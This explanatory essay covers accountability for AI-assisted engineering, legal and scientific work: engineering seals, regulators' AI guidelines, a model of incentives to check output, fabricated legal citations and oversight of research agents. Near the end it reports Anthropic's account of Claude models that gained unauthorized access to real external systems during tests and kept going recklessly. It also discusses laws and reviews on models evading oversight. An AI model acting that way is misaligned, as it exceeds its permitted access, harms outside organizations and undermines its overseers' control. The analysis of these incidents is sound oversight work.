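This strictness is meant to keep unlicensed designers from finishing a set of plans and paying an engineer to stamp them. An engineer who seals whatever an AI agent produces is doing much the same thing as an engineer who stamps those plans.

The seal shows who is accountable for a document, but not who wrote it or had the ideas. NSPE's code of ethics has a separate rule on credit, which requires engineers to give it "to those to whom credit is due". If a junior engineer designs a roof and her supervisor seals the drawings, the supervisor is accountable for the roof but still owes her credit for the design. A scientific byline has to show both who is accountable and who deserves credit.

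### What a board can do

A licensing board can reprimand or fine an engineer, or suspend or revoke her license. *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), training material from North Carolina's transportation department, lists milder options that some boards have: restricting the kind of work she may do, requiring more education and making her retake an exam. Boards also record their decisions in a shared database, so an engineer who loses her license in one state can't easily hide it from another.

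These powers cover only part of engineering. Most states exempt engineers who work on their employer's products, so the people who designed the pressure cooker lids probably wouldn't have needed a license. NSPE thinks that people who build or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers.

Boards also struggle to act against people who have no license to revoke. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) describes contractors on freelance websites who put real engineers' seals on their own work without permission. Many of the contractors are abroad, and most boards have no authority to take the websites to court. Often the engineer finds out only when a client or a reviewing official contacts her about a design she has never seen.

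### The Hyatt Regency collapse

The best-known test of responsible charge came on July 17, 1981, when two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell during a dance. The collapse killed 114 people and injured more than 200.

The walkways hung one above the other on steel rods. In the original drawings, each rod ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor one, and each walkway rested on its own nuts. This design required the steel fabricator to cut a screw thread along much of each rod, so it asked to replace each rod with two shorter ones, one from the ceiling to the upper walkway and the other from the upper walkway to the lower one.

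This looked like a small change, but it left the lower walkway hanging from the upper one. If two people are holding the same rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the other's legs, the rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's hands have to hold twice as much. In the same way, the change doubled the load on the nuts under the upper walkway. Federal investigators found that even the original connection would have had only about 60% of the strength that the city's building code required.

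Jack Gillum had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, who worked for Gillum's firm, was the project engineer. Neither had calculated whether the connection could carry the load. They had expected the fabricator to design the connection, but the drawings did not make this clear. The fabricator later testified that it had phoned the firm to get the change approved, which the firm denied. However, the firm had put its review stamp on shop drawings that showed the two rods and returned them.

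Missouri's licensing board revoked both engineers' licenses, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988). To decide whether the engineers had been grossly negligent or merely careless, the court defined gross negligence as conduct that shows conscious indifference to a professional duty. The board could infer Duncan's indifference from his failure to check a critical connection when he had a duty to make sure the structure was safe. It did not have to prove that he knew the connection was weak.

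The engineers also argued that it was customary to leave connections to the fabricator. The court replied that custom could not remove a responsibility the law gave the engineer. Gillum objected that he was losing his license for Duncan's mistakes. But Missouri law made engineers personally responsible for the plans they sealed, so he remained responsible for work he delegated.

The US research misconduct rule would be more lenient toward a similar failure, because Duncan and Gillum could have said that they followed a common practice and knew of no particular danger. Under the engineering rule, failing to check was enough to make them guilty. Dr. Novak's unchecked matching step in the kidney study resembles the unchecked connection, though it was less obvious that lives depended on the matching step.

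Gillum ran the firm and could have ordered a calculation or refused to seal the drawings until he had seen one, so he was not a moral crumple zone either.

### Case 24-2

NSPE publishes opinions on ethical problems engineers might face. These are guidance, since NSPE doesn't license anyone. In Case 24-2, an environmental engineer has to write a report on a groundwater contaminant at a site and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure there. The engineer has monitored the site for over a year but is not a confident writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts has just retired.

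The engineer therefore uses AI for both jobs. For the report, they enter the client's information and refine the prompts to get a draft. They check the key facts against journal articles, search the web for copied phrases and adjust some of the wording. For the design, they enter the client's information into a drafting tool they have never used, then give the plans only a cursory review. The client finds that the report reads as if two people wrote it, but is otherwise satisfied with it. The plans have misaligned dimensions and leave out safety features that local regulations require.

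NSPE's ethics board reached three conclusions:

- **The report** was partly ethical. The engineer was competent and checked it thoroughly, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had not cited the necessary technical sources.
- **The design documents** were a failure of responsible charge. Using AI to draft them was not wrong in itself, but sealing them and giving them to the client after such a weak check was.
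- **Disclosure** was not a duty unless the contract required it. However, the board thought engineers should consider telling clients when AI plays a significant part in the work.

The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with NSPE's own definition. The AI drafted the report and the engineer reviewed it afterwards, which the definition seems to rule out. The board may have counted the engineer's knowledge of the site and choice of inputs as involvement, but the engineer supplied the inputs for the plans too. The main difference between the two jobs was how carefully the engineer checked the output, so in practice the board seems to have judged responsible charge largely by the quality of the review.

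The board also inferred the poor review partly from the errors the client found. If the AI had happened to produce correct plans, the engineer would have been just as careless, but the client would have had nothing to complain about. A licensing board that relies on complaints would then not have learned of the careless review.

The board's answer on disclosure is inconsistent. In its discussion, the board says that AI "fundamentally shaped" both documents and that this warranted disclosure under the rule about giving credit. In its conclusion, it compares AI to other design software, which engineers don't have to mention. The engineer is fully answerable under either view, but a client who knew that a new tool had drafted the plans could have checked them more carefully for omissions.

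### What North Carolina requires

Licensing boards have started to turn these ideas into more specific instructions. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI as a tool that the state's engineering laws do not directly ban. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) gives a reason for keeping it a tool, stating that AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace an engineer's judgment.

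North Carolina goes into more detail. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* in July of that year. They cover four main points:

- The engineer controls what goes into the AI system, and uses only data that a licensed person has verified as accurate and complete.
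- She should not use AI for a project in which she doesn't already have competence through education and experience.
- She keeps detailed records of the inputs, the outputs, her assessment of the tool and how she validated the results.
- She must be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

The engineer in responsible charge should review the work while it is in progress, have the authority to change or reject it, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

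The requirement to be able to reproduce the output is the most demanding, but its meaning is not entirely clear. An engineer who uses AI to choose the size of a steel beam can easily repeat the calculation by hand. If the AI compares 50,000 layouts for a roof truss and picks the lightest, she could not repeat the whole search, but she could use ordinary structural software to check whether the chosen truss is strong enough. Whether she has met the requirement depends on whether "the output" means the choice of truss or the evidence that it is safe.

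The guidelines also require only that an engineer be able to reproduce the output, not that she always do so. In the kidney case, Dr. Novak reran part of the agent's code, which repeated the mistake. If she had matched the records to patients with her own method, she would probably have got a smaller number of patients and started asking questions. But she could have met this requirement by having the skill to do that, even if she never used it.

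### What Newfoundland and Labrador requires

Professional Engineers and Geoscientists Newfoundland and Labrador (PEGNL), the regulator in that Canadian province, took a more permissive approach in May 2026. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) accepts that engineers cannot inspect the internal logic of most tools based on large language models, but allows them to use such tools if they review the results more closely and verify them independently.

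Engineers should also test a tool on problems with known answers, see how its output changes when the inputs change, and look for cases where it fails. If the tool comes from an outside company, they should check that the company is reputable and has published the tool's known limitations. In PEGNL's examples, an engineer may let AI optimize a structural design if she then checks the result manually, but she may not rely on AI alone for an earthquake analysis.

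| | North Carolina | Newfoundland and Labrador |
|---|---|---|
| What the engineer must be able to do | Reproduce the output without AI | Verify the output independently |
| Tools nobody can inspect | No separate rule | Allowed with closer review |
| Telling the client | No rule | Required if AI materially influences the work |
| Duties of firms | No separate rule | Approve tools, check outputs and audit AI systems |

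Unlike NSPE, PEGNL makes disclosure a clear duty. It also says engineers cannot use software as a defense in disciplinary proceedings, much as California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. If someone complains, its complaints committee will look at how the engineer tested the tool and reviewed the results. Firms also have duties, which is sensible because employers usually decide which tools their engineers use and how much time they get to check the results.

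The weak point is that PEGNL lets engineers verify AI output using "traditional methods or professional judgment". A separate calculation is a traditional method, but an engineer who only read the plans and found them plausible could claim to have used professional judgment. The engineer in Case 24-2 could have made the same claim about the groundwater design.

### What NCEES decided

NCEES adopted its position statement on AI in 2025. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the text to the state's engineers in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). Under the statement, engineers keep ultimate responsibility for decisions, must check AI outputs independently and must not use AI to practice outside their competence. NCEES also urges each licensing board to write its own rules. The Idaho board notes that the statement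 is not part of Idaho law.

NCEES met again in Nevada in August 2026, but apparently made no major new decision about AI. None of the 96 motions on its agenda mentioned AI in the title. Its committees had discussed the subject, though. The education committee suggested training on how to keep responsible charge when using AI, and a database of what each state allows. The law enforcement committee thought new model rules were needed because fake seals were becoming more common, but wanted to settle on better security measures first.

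For now, an engineer licensed in several states may therefore have to follow different rules in each.

### Can an engineer take charge of work she could not have done?

AI agents may soon produce many designs that no engineer at a firm could have come up with. It is not obvious whether any of the firm's engineers could properly seal such a design.

North Carolina's guidelines suggest the answer is no, at least if "output" means the design itself. A good reason for this is that someone who could have produced a set of plans knows what should be in them. The client in Case 24-2 noticed that safety features were missing, and an engineer can't find a missing part by checking the parts that are there. At the Hyatt, too, the fatal problem was a calculation nobody had done. An engineer who doesn't know how to design something may not know which calculations to ask for.

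PEGNL's guideline supports the opposite answer. Engineers have long sealed work that depends on software they did not write and could not replace with hand calculations. In an earlier opinion, Case 90-6, NSPE accepted computer-aided design for documents prepared by the engineer or under her direction and control. Checking a design is also often easier than finding it. Suppose an AI agent proposes a strangely shaped bracket for a footbridge. If an engineer has set the loads and safety margins beforehand, calculates the stresses with separate software and has a laboratory pull a sample until it breaks, she can know as much about the bracket's strength as if she had drawn it herself.

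The second answer seems right for the bracket, but it would not justify sealing everything. Suppose the agent recommends a new alloy and predicts it will resist corrosion for 50 years. If nobody has a reliable theory of how the alloy corrodes, and the laboratory has only six weeks, the engineer can't verify the prediction and has little on which to base a professional judgment. An engineer should be allowed to seal a result she could not have produced only if she knows how it could fail and has a check, independent of the AI, that would probably reveal a failure.

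Responsible charge resembles the proposal that a guarantor should answer for the validation procedure instead of the model's reasoning, but it also requires her to take part from the beginning. That might matter little for a mathematical proof, since Lean can verify the steps even if she joins late. It would have mattered a great deal in the kidney study, where the agent chose the question and decided how to match the records before Dr. Novak read anything. Under NSPE's definition, she was never in responsible charge. To qualify, she would have had to approve the question and the analysis plan, including the rule for matching patients, and follow the agent's work as it happened.

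Neither NSPE's definition nor the two guidelines limit how many documents an engineer may seal. But taking part from the beginning takes time, and an engineer who sealed hundreds of designs in a year would struggle to convince a board that she had been actively engaged in all of them from conception to completion.

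## Whether answerable people check, and how much they can check

Naming someone to answer for a result protects readers only if that person checks it. Checking takes time and may turn up an error that stops them from publishing. A small mathematical model with invented numbers can illustrate when the threat of punishment makes checking worthwhile.

### When checking pays

Suppose an AI agent gives a researcher a result that is wrong with probability p. Checking takes her effort k, and she catches a share c of errors. Publishing earns her R in reputation and rewards. If she publishes an error, someone exposes it with probability d, and she loses L.

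If she publishes without checking, she can expect R − pdL. If she checks, she pays k, has to withhold the paper with probability pc, and still publishes an error with probability p(1 − c). She can then expect R(1 − pc) − p(1 − c)dL − k. Checking is the better choice when

pc(dL − R) > k

The left side is the chance that the check catches an error, multiplied by what she gains from not publishing the error. That gain is the expected penalty she avoids, dL, minus the credit she gives up, R.

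Let p = 0.1, c = 0.8, d = 0.5, L = 100 and k = 2. If R is 20, the left side is 0.08 × 30 = 2.4, which is more than k, so she checks. If R is 30, it is 1.6, which is less than k, so she doesn't. She stops checking once R passes 25, but she would gain from publishing an error she knew about only if R passed 50. Between 25 and 50, she would withdraw a result she knew to be false, but she won't spend time looking for errors.

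A separate signer who answers for the paper but gets no credit loses nothing when the paper is withheld, so R is not part of her calculation. Someone who gets the credit but can't lose anything has no reason to check.

| Who decides whether to check | Checks if | Gain from checking, before its cost of 2 | Checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited and answerable, R = 20 | pc(dL − R) > k | 2.4 | Yes |
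| Credited and answerable, R = 30 | pc(dL − R) > k | 1.6 | No |
| Answerable only | pcdL > k | 4 | Yes |
| Credited only | Never | Below zero | No |

The signer needs a fixed fee of at least 3, which she must receive whether or not she approves the paper. The check costs her 2, and even after checking she approves an error 2% of the time, which costs her another 1 on average.

In the model, it is better to separate credit from accountability when the rewards for publishing are large. But a separate signer is useful only if she can block the paper. If it will be published anyway, finding an error saves her nothing, so she doesn't check. She then expects to lose 5 and will ask for a fee of at least 5, so whoever hires her pays more than before and gets no checking. If she can't refuse the job, she is a moral crumple zone.

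Paying her only when she approves can also stop her from checking. The fee then takes the place of R, and she won't check if it exceeds 25. A small fee would do little harm, but the larger reward for approving might be keeping her job or winning the client's next contract. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work for the company. It could have lost this business by refusing to approve the accounts.

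### More results than anyone can check

Suppose the agents produce 100 results a month and the person who answers for them has time to check 40. Those 40 contain four errors on average, of which she misses 0.8. The other 60 contain six. If all 100 are published, they will contain 6.8 errors on average, compared with two if she had time to check everything, and a harsher penalty would not give her that time.

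It can make her refuse to sign, though, if she gets no credit. A researcher with R = 20 prefers to check, but when she runs out of time she still expects to gain 15 from each unchecked result, so she publishes all 60 of them. A signer on a fixed fee expects to lose 5 on each and refuses. Her refusal means only 0.8 errors get through that month, but 60 results wait, and her employer has a strong reason to find a less careful signer.

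She could instead give every result 40% of a full check. If each hour of checking catches the same share of errors, 6.8 errors still get through. If the shorter check catches half the errors, as it might when most are obvious, five get through.

### Lawyers who sign invented citations

Courts keep finding citations that an AI system invented, even though lawyers have good reasons to check their work. In US federal courts, a lawyer's signature on a document certifies that she made a reasonable inquiry into what it says. Looking up whether a cited case exists usually takes minutes, and the opposing lawyer wants to find mistakes.

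Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of these cases. He had found 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that more than half of the cases he had listed by October were from 2026.

Courts have imposed serious penalties on lawyers over their use of AI. A federal judge barred a California attorney from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered the attorney to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal against a murder conviction contained police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder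 conviction appeal*. Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that a judge removed lawyers on both sides of a case after finding that both had used AI.

Some lawyers failed to check even after someone had caught them. Mike Masnick of Techdirt describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation who cited fake cases, then filed a corrected brief that cited more. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who had used AI to revise a brief. After a complaint about invented quotations, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left in the false descriptions of the cases. These lawyers knew their opponents were reading closely, so a low risk of exposure can't explain what they did.

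Lack of time may explain some failures to check. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) cites several cases in which attorneys blamed it for not checking carefully. The paper also quotes judges who raised penalties because milder ones had not worked. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, and California's state bar has proposed an explicit duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate. These rules would make it harder to plead ignorance but would not give lawyers more time to check.

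### Why the counts are not rates

Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't show what share of lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings used AI, and the database doesn't include lawyers who looked up every citation. It also misses fakes that nobody noticed, since Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material.

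Coverage also varies by country. In October, 1,492 of 2,184 cases came from the United States (Vaquill, 2026), though this partly reflects how easy American court records are to search. Many of the people caught were litigants representing themselves, who have no law license to lose and often no access to a commercial legal database.

The quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by November 23, a pace that would bring it to about 200, though some recent decisions may not have reached Charlotin yet. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, lawyers may be checking no more than before. The errors may also have become harder to spot, since searching for a real case by name won't reveal that its description is false.

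Scientific references allow a fairer count, because researchers can check every reference, not just those that drew complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that authors cited 146,932 nonexistent works in 2025. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found invented citations in the proceedings of leading conferences, even though it counted only references that cited nonexistent works or had badly wrong author lists.

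These results fit the model quite well. A scientist gets credit for her paper, and readers rarely look up a minor reference, so she has little reason to open every source she cites. Yin also found that invented references disproportionately name men and scholars who are already prominent, so these groups get credit for work nobody did.

### Trusting the AI too much

The researcher in the model knows how often the AI is wrong, but real people have to guess. With the numbers above, a signer checks only if she thinks the error rate is above 5%. If the true rate is 10% but she believes it is 2%, the check seems worth 0.8 to her, so she skips it.

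This can happen even if the signer makes no mistake. Suppose a better agent gets only 4% of its results wrong. She correctly decides that checking is no longer worth the effort, so four errors in every 100 results reach readers, up from two when the agent was worse and she checked everything.

Wrong suggestions can strongly affect experts' judgments. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what appeared to be an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced classified 80% correctly when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. The radiologists may have been less careful than they would be at work, because no patient's health depended on their answers.

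Confidence in the AI seems to matter outside medicine too. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, and those who trusted their own skills more reported more. These findings are self-reported, and Zaccagnino and colleagues warn against generalizing from such surveys to all scientists in their field. They also cite a study in which people judged misinformation better with an AI's help but showed no lasting improvement on their own, which would be a problem for anyone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

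People can trust an AI tool too much because it comes from a respected brand. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author had taken legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. Westlaw is one of the main legal research services, but *Commit or Abstain?* cites an evaluation in which commercial tools of this kind gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries.

Past experience can mislead people too. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% with early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have had a 22% chance of containing at least one invented citation in mid-2024 and a 74% chance with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure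 ones, which take longer to check. The models tested were the defaults for free users, and the decline in Charlotin's count suggests their successors may be better.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

Limiting how much each person can publish would ease the shortage of checking time. Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month. It received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out good practice with AI.

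An author limited to two papers a month would have enough time to check them, since 24 papers a year at 40 hours each would take 960 hours. But the limit, like the cap on laboratory directors, restricts something easy to count, which is how many papers each person submits. It doesn't cover everyone on the byline, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out, so large collaborations can take turns submitting. Ten colleagues could post 20 papers a month with all ten names on each.

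Where authors can't get around it, a limit might improve checking for a different reason. A researcher in the model loses R when she finds an error, because she has nothing else to publish. If her agents produce ten results a month and she can submit only two, she can replace the faulty paper with another and still earn R. Checking then pays if

pc(1 − p)dL > k

The factor 1 − p accounts for the chance that the replacement is wrong too. With the same numbers, the left side is 3.6, so she checks however large R is. Rejected papers also count toward the limit, which gives her another reason not to waste a submission.

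Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now limits how much science enters the record according to how much time its volunteer moderators have. The limit does treat a careful researcher with 12 good results the same as a careless one with 12 bad ones. It would be better to let people post more if they could show that someone had checked each paper, but arXiv would then need someone to examine that evidence.

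The limit did not reduce total submissions at first. They rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). arXiv also bans authors for one year if they leave obvious signs of unchecked AI text in a paper, such as a note telling the author to fill in a table "with the real numbers from your experiments". After the ban, they must get each paper accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it. Critics call the policy unenforceable, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports, and it can't catch an author who deletes the note and invents the numbers.

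### Whether AI can do the checking

AI could do some of the checking that people don't have time for. Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal briefs and tested whether AI could find them. GPT-5, with access to search tools, found 84.4% of the errors, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Its overall score implies that about three in five of its warnings were false alarms, and someone has to look into every warning.

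Judging whether research is worth doing is harder, because no database has the answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had rated the proposals, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test includes only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

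The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs in August 2026. Chance agreement is 50%, and Baig and colleagues put the figure for human researchers at 77%. Most other models scored near chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, two newer models also scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

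With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The human figure is also uncertain, and rises to 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test also involves choosing the better idea, not finding errors in a finished paper. Still, a university would be unwise to let one of these models decide which of its agents' projects are worth a human's time.

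### What Lean leaves to the checker

Mathematics has a much better automatic checker in Lean, which verifies the steps of a proof so that a mathematician doesn't have to. It can also list the axioms a proof relies on and flag any gap the author filled with a placeholder.

An author whose theorem passes Lean's check still has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. For example, Lean's ordinary subtraction for natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0. A theorem stating that the difference between two quantities is never negative would pass even if the author meant a difference that can be negative. A theorem can also pass because its conditions are impossible to meet, as any claim about even primes greater than 2 would.

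She also has to know what the theorem means outside the formal language. A Lean proof about fluid equations does not show that real water behaves as the equations predict. In the kidney study, Lean could have confirmed that a statistical formula was correct, but not that each row of data was a different patient.

Finding the sources still takes as long as before. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* asks authors to actively try to find the work that made a result possible, and to say so in the paper if they can't attribute an idea properly. Suppose checking a paper takes 40 hours, with 30 spent on the proof, four on the statement and six on the literature. Lean removes the 30 hours, so someone with 1,600 hours a year can check 160 papers instead of 40. She would then spend 960 of those hours searching for earlier work, and if agents produced ten times as many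 proofs, she would still fall far behind.

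## What each division means for the oversight of automated research

A hypothetical AI company runs a laboratory where research agents it built look for better battery materials. The agents produce 100 results a month, of which ten are wrong on average, and the staff can fully check only 40. The company has to decide whose name goes on each result and who answers for it. Its choice of names affects who wants to check results and what happens to the 60 the staff can't fully check, though it doesn't give them more time for checking.

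### Five divisions in one laboratory

| Division | Who would notice an error | Who can stop release | Who has a motive to look | What record remains | Who can face sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scientist has credit and accountability | The scientist, if she has time to check | The scientist | The scientist, unless publishing pays too well | Her notes and any logs she keeps | The scientist |
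| The model has the credit and a human signer answers | The signer, if he has time to check | The signer, if managers can't overrule him | The signer | A byline that reveals the AI's role, and his signed statement | The signer |
| The company has both | Its reviewers, or outsiders later | Its managers | The company, if exposure would cost more than delay | Full logs, which it can keep private | The company |
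| A scientist has the credit and the company answers | The company's reviewers | The scientist or the managers | Mainly the company | Her paper and the company's logs | The company |
| The model has the credit and nobody answers | Readers | Nobody in particular | Rivals and people the error harms | Perhaps only the model's name | Nobody |

When one scientist holds both roles, the person who decides whether to publish also understands the work, at least for the results she checks. If she has spent twenty years on batteries, she may sense that a result is too good to be true before she can say why. She also has a reputation to protect. But she would be the author of 1,200 papers a year. As in the model of checking, she will publish the unchecked ones too if she gains enough from each paper, and nobody else has the job of stopping her.

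A signer who gets no credit doesn't have that temptation, and readers get a more accurate idea of who found the result. But if he approves at most 40 results a month, at least 720 will be waiting by the end of the first year. His managers will want to overrule him or find someone faster. If they can overrule him, he becomes a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for errors he had little power to prevent.

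The company can do things that no single signer can. If the agents have been reading a temperature sensor in the wrong units, a scientist might correct her own paper, but the company can search its logs for every result that used the sensor and withdraw them all. It can also afford to compensate people. The usual failure is that the company investigates itself, perhaps after its publicity staff have announced the result. The people who ran the agents and the reviewers may also each have assumed that the other group had checked the sensor.

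Crediting the scientist but holding the company accountable makes most sense for faults in the agents that no user could have found. The company can fix such faults for everyone, and being accountable for them gives it a good reason to test the agents properly. The scientist still has a reason to choose interesting problems, but she has little to lose if her results are wrong. The company must therefore check the results itself or write terms that make her accountable for them.

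It is acceptable for nobody to be accountable for a result when anyone can easily check it, or when it would do little harm if wrong. Timothy Gowers's imagined theorems without owners fit the first case, and a public list of 10,000 battery additives, clearly labeled as untested, might fit the second. But if the label gets lost, another laboratory's agents could build on a wrong entry, and nobody would have a duty to withdraw it.

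### What agents do while they work

These divisions determine who is accountable for a finding, but an agent can also do harm while producing a true one. If it breaks into a rival's server and takes unpublished measurements, the resulting paper might be entirely correct. A guarantor who reran the analysis would find nothing wrong, and a check before publication would come too late to prevent the theft.

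Someone accountable for a finding has to understand the finished work, and someone accountable for the agents' conduct has to limit what the agents can access and be able to stop them while they run. Journals mostly ask about the paper, but the principal investigator in a drug trial is responsible for both the data and the participants' safety.

Anthropic had to explain this kind of conduct in 2026, after several Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Each run lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours.

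Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on July 30. The company had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

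In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that corrected its earlier explanation in a way that makes the company look worse. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that the internet they saw was simulated. It now concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said.

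Anthropic uses "we" when it explains the incidents. The assessment has a section at the end for authors and acknowledgments, but crediting people for an analysis is different from identifying who made the decisions it criticizes. For example, Anthropic writes that removing some alignment training from Claude Mythos 5 was "a mistake stemming from imperfect information". Employees had found the version without that training much more usable. Anthropic doesn't name the person who approved the change in that passage, or say whether anyone could have refused it.

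Publishing an engineer's name after a mistake could turn the engineer into a moral crumple zone and discourage colleagues from reporting problems. But the company could have given the job title of whoever approved the change. It has named people for their judgments before. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) signed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assesses the risks from the company's models, and the report also names the two internal reviewers. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the internal team had the same information as the authors and wrote a critique that disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

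### What the law asks of AI companies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to the danger of trusting them too much, override their output and stop them. Under Article 26, organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organizations must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months.

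These articles cover what overseers must know and what they can stop. "Support" might include giving overseers enough time, but the Act sets no general limit on how much one person may oversee. The organization pays any fines, so what overseers stand to lose depends on their employer.

Few research laboratories would have to follow these two articles. The Act's high-risk list includes hiring, exam grading and credit scoring, but not the search for battery materials. Article 2 also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing on AI systems before they reach the market. A company could therefore let agents design its next model without having to appoint a human overseer under Article 26.

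The market exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But Anthropic's tests were supposed to be simulations, and it is unclear whether a test that reaches the real internet by accident would count as real-world testing. The exemptions make sense for a doctoral student, who shouldn't need a compliance department to try out an algorithm, but they suit a company that runs thousands of agents much less well.

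Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, and several have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on how to meet them. One of its commitments divides responsibility for severe risks within the company. A board committee or similar body oversees the risks, executives manage them, and someone such as a chief risk officer supports and monitors that work. Internal or outside auditors may check the arrangement. The company must give these people enough staff, money and information.

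This would help when reviewers each assume that someone else looked at the sensor. However, the code does not give the risk officer a veto over research or require the company to publish anyone's name. The Act's preamble suggests that the duties for general-purpose models do not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, unless the model is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. A research model that never leaves the company might therefore be exempt.

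California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their own models. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around human oversight. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires a similar framework but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

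Both laws hold the company accountable and require little of named people. A company can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, a small sum for those subject to the strictest duties, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Executives can go to prison under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act for certifying false accounts, but neither law has such a penalty for certifying a false safety report. The first version that New York's legislature passed, in June 2025, would have made companies put senior staff in charge of compliance, but even that version would have fined only the company.

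SB 53 does more for individuals as whistleblowers. Employees who assess critical safety risks can report a serious danger without losing their jobs, and the largest developers must give them an anonymous way to do so internally. The law does not give these employees the authority to stop the work they report.

SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report the test incidents. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected. If it had not, the affected organizations might never have learned whose model had entered their systems.

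### What an outside examiner adds

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that as of July the company's models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions (misalignment). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were reliable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

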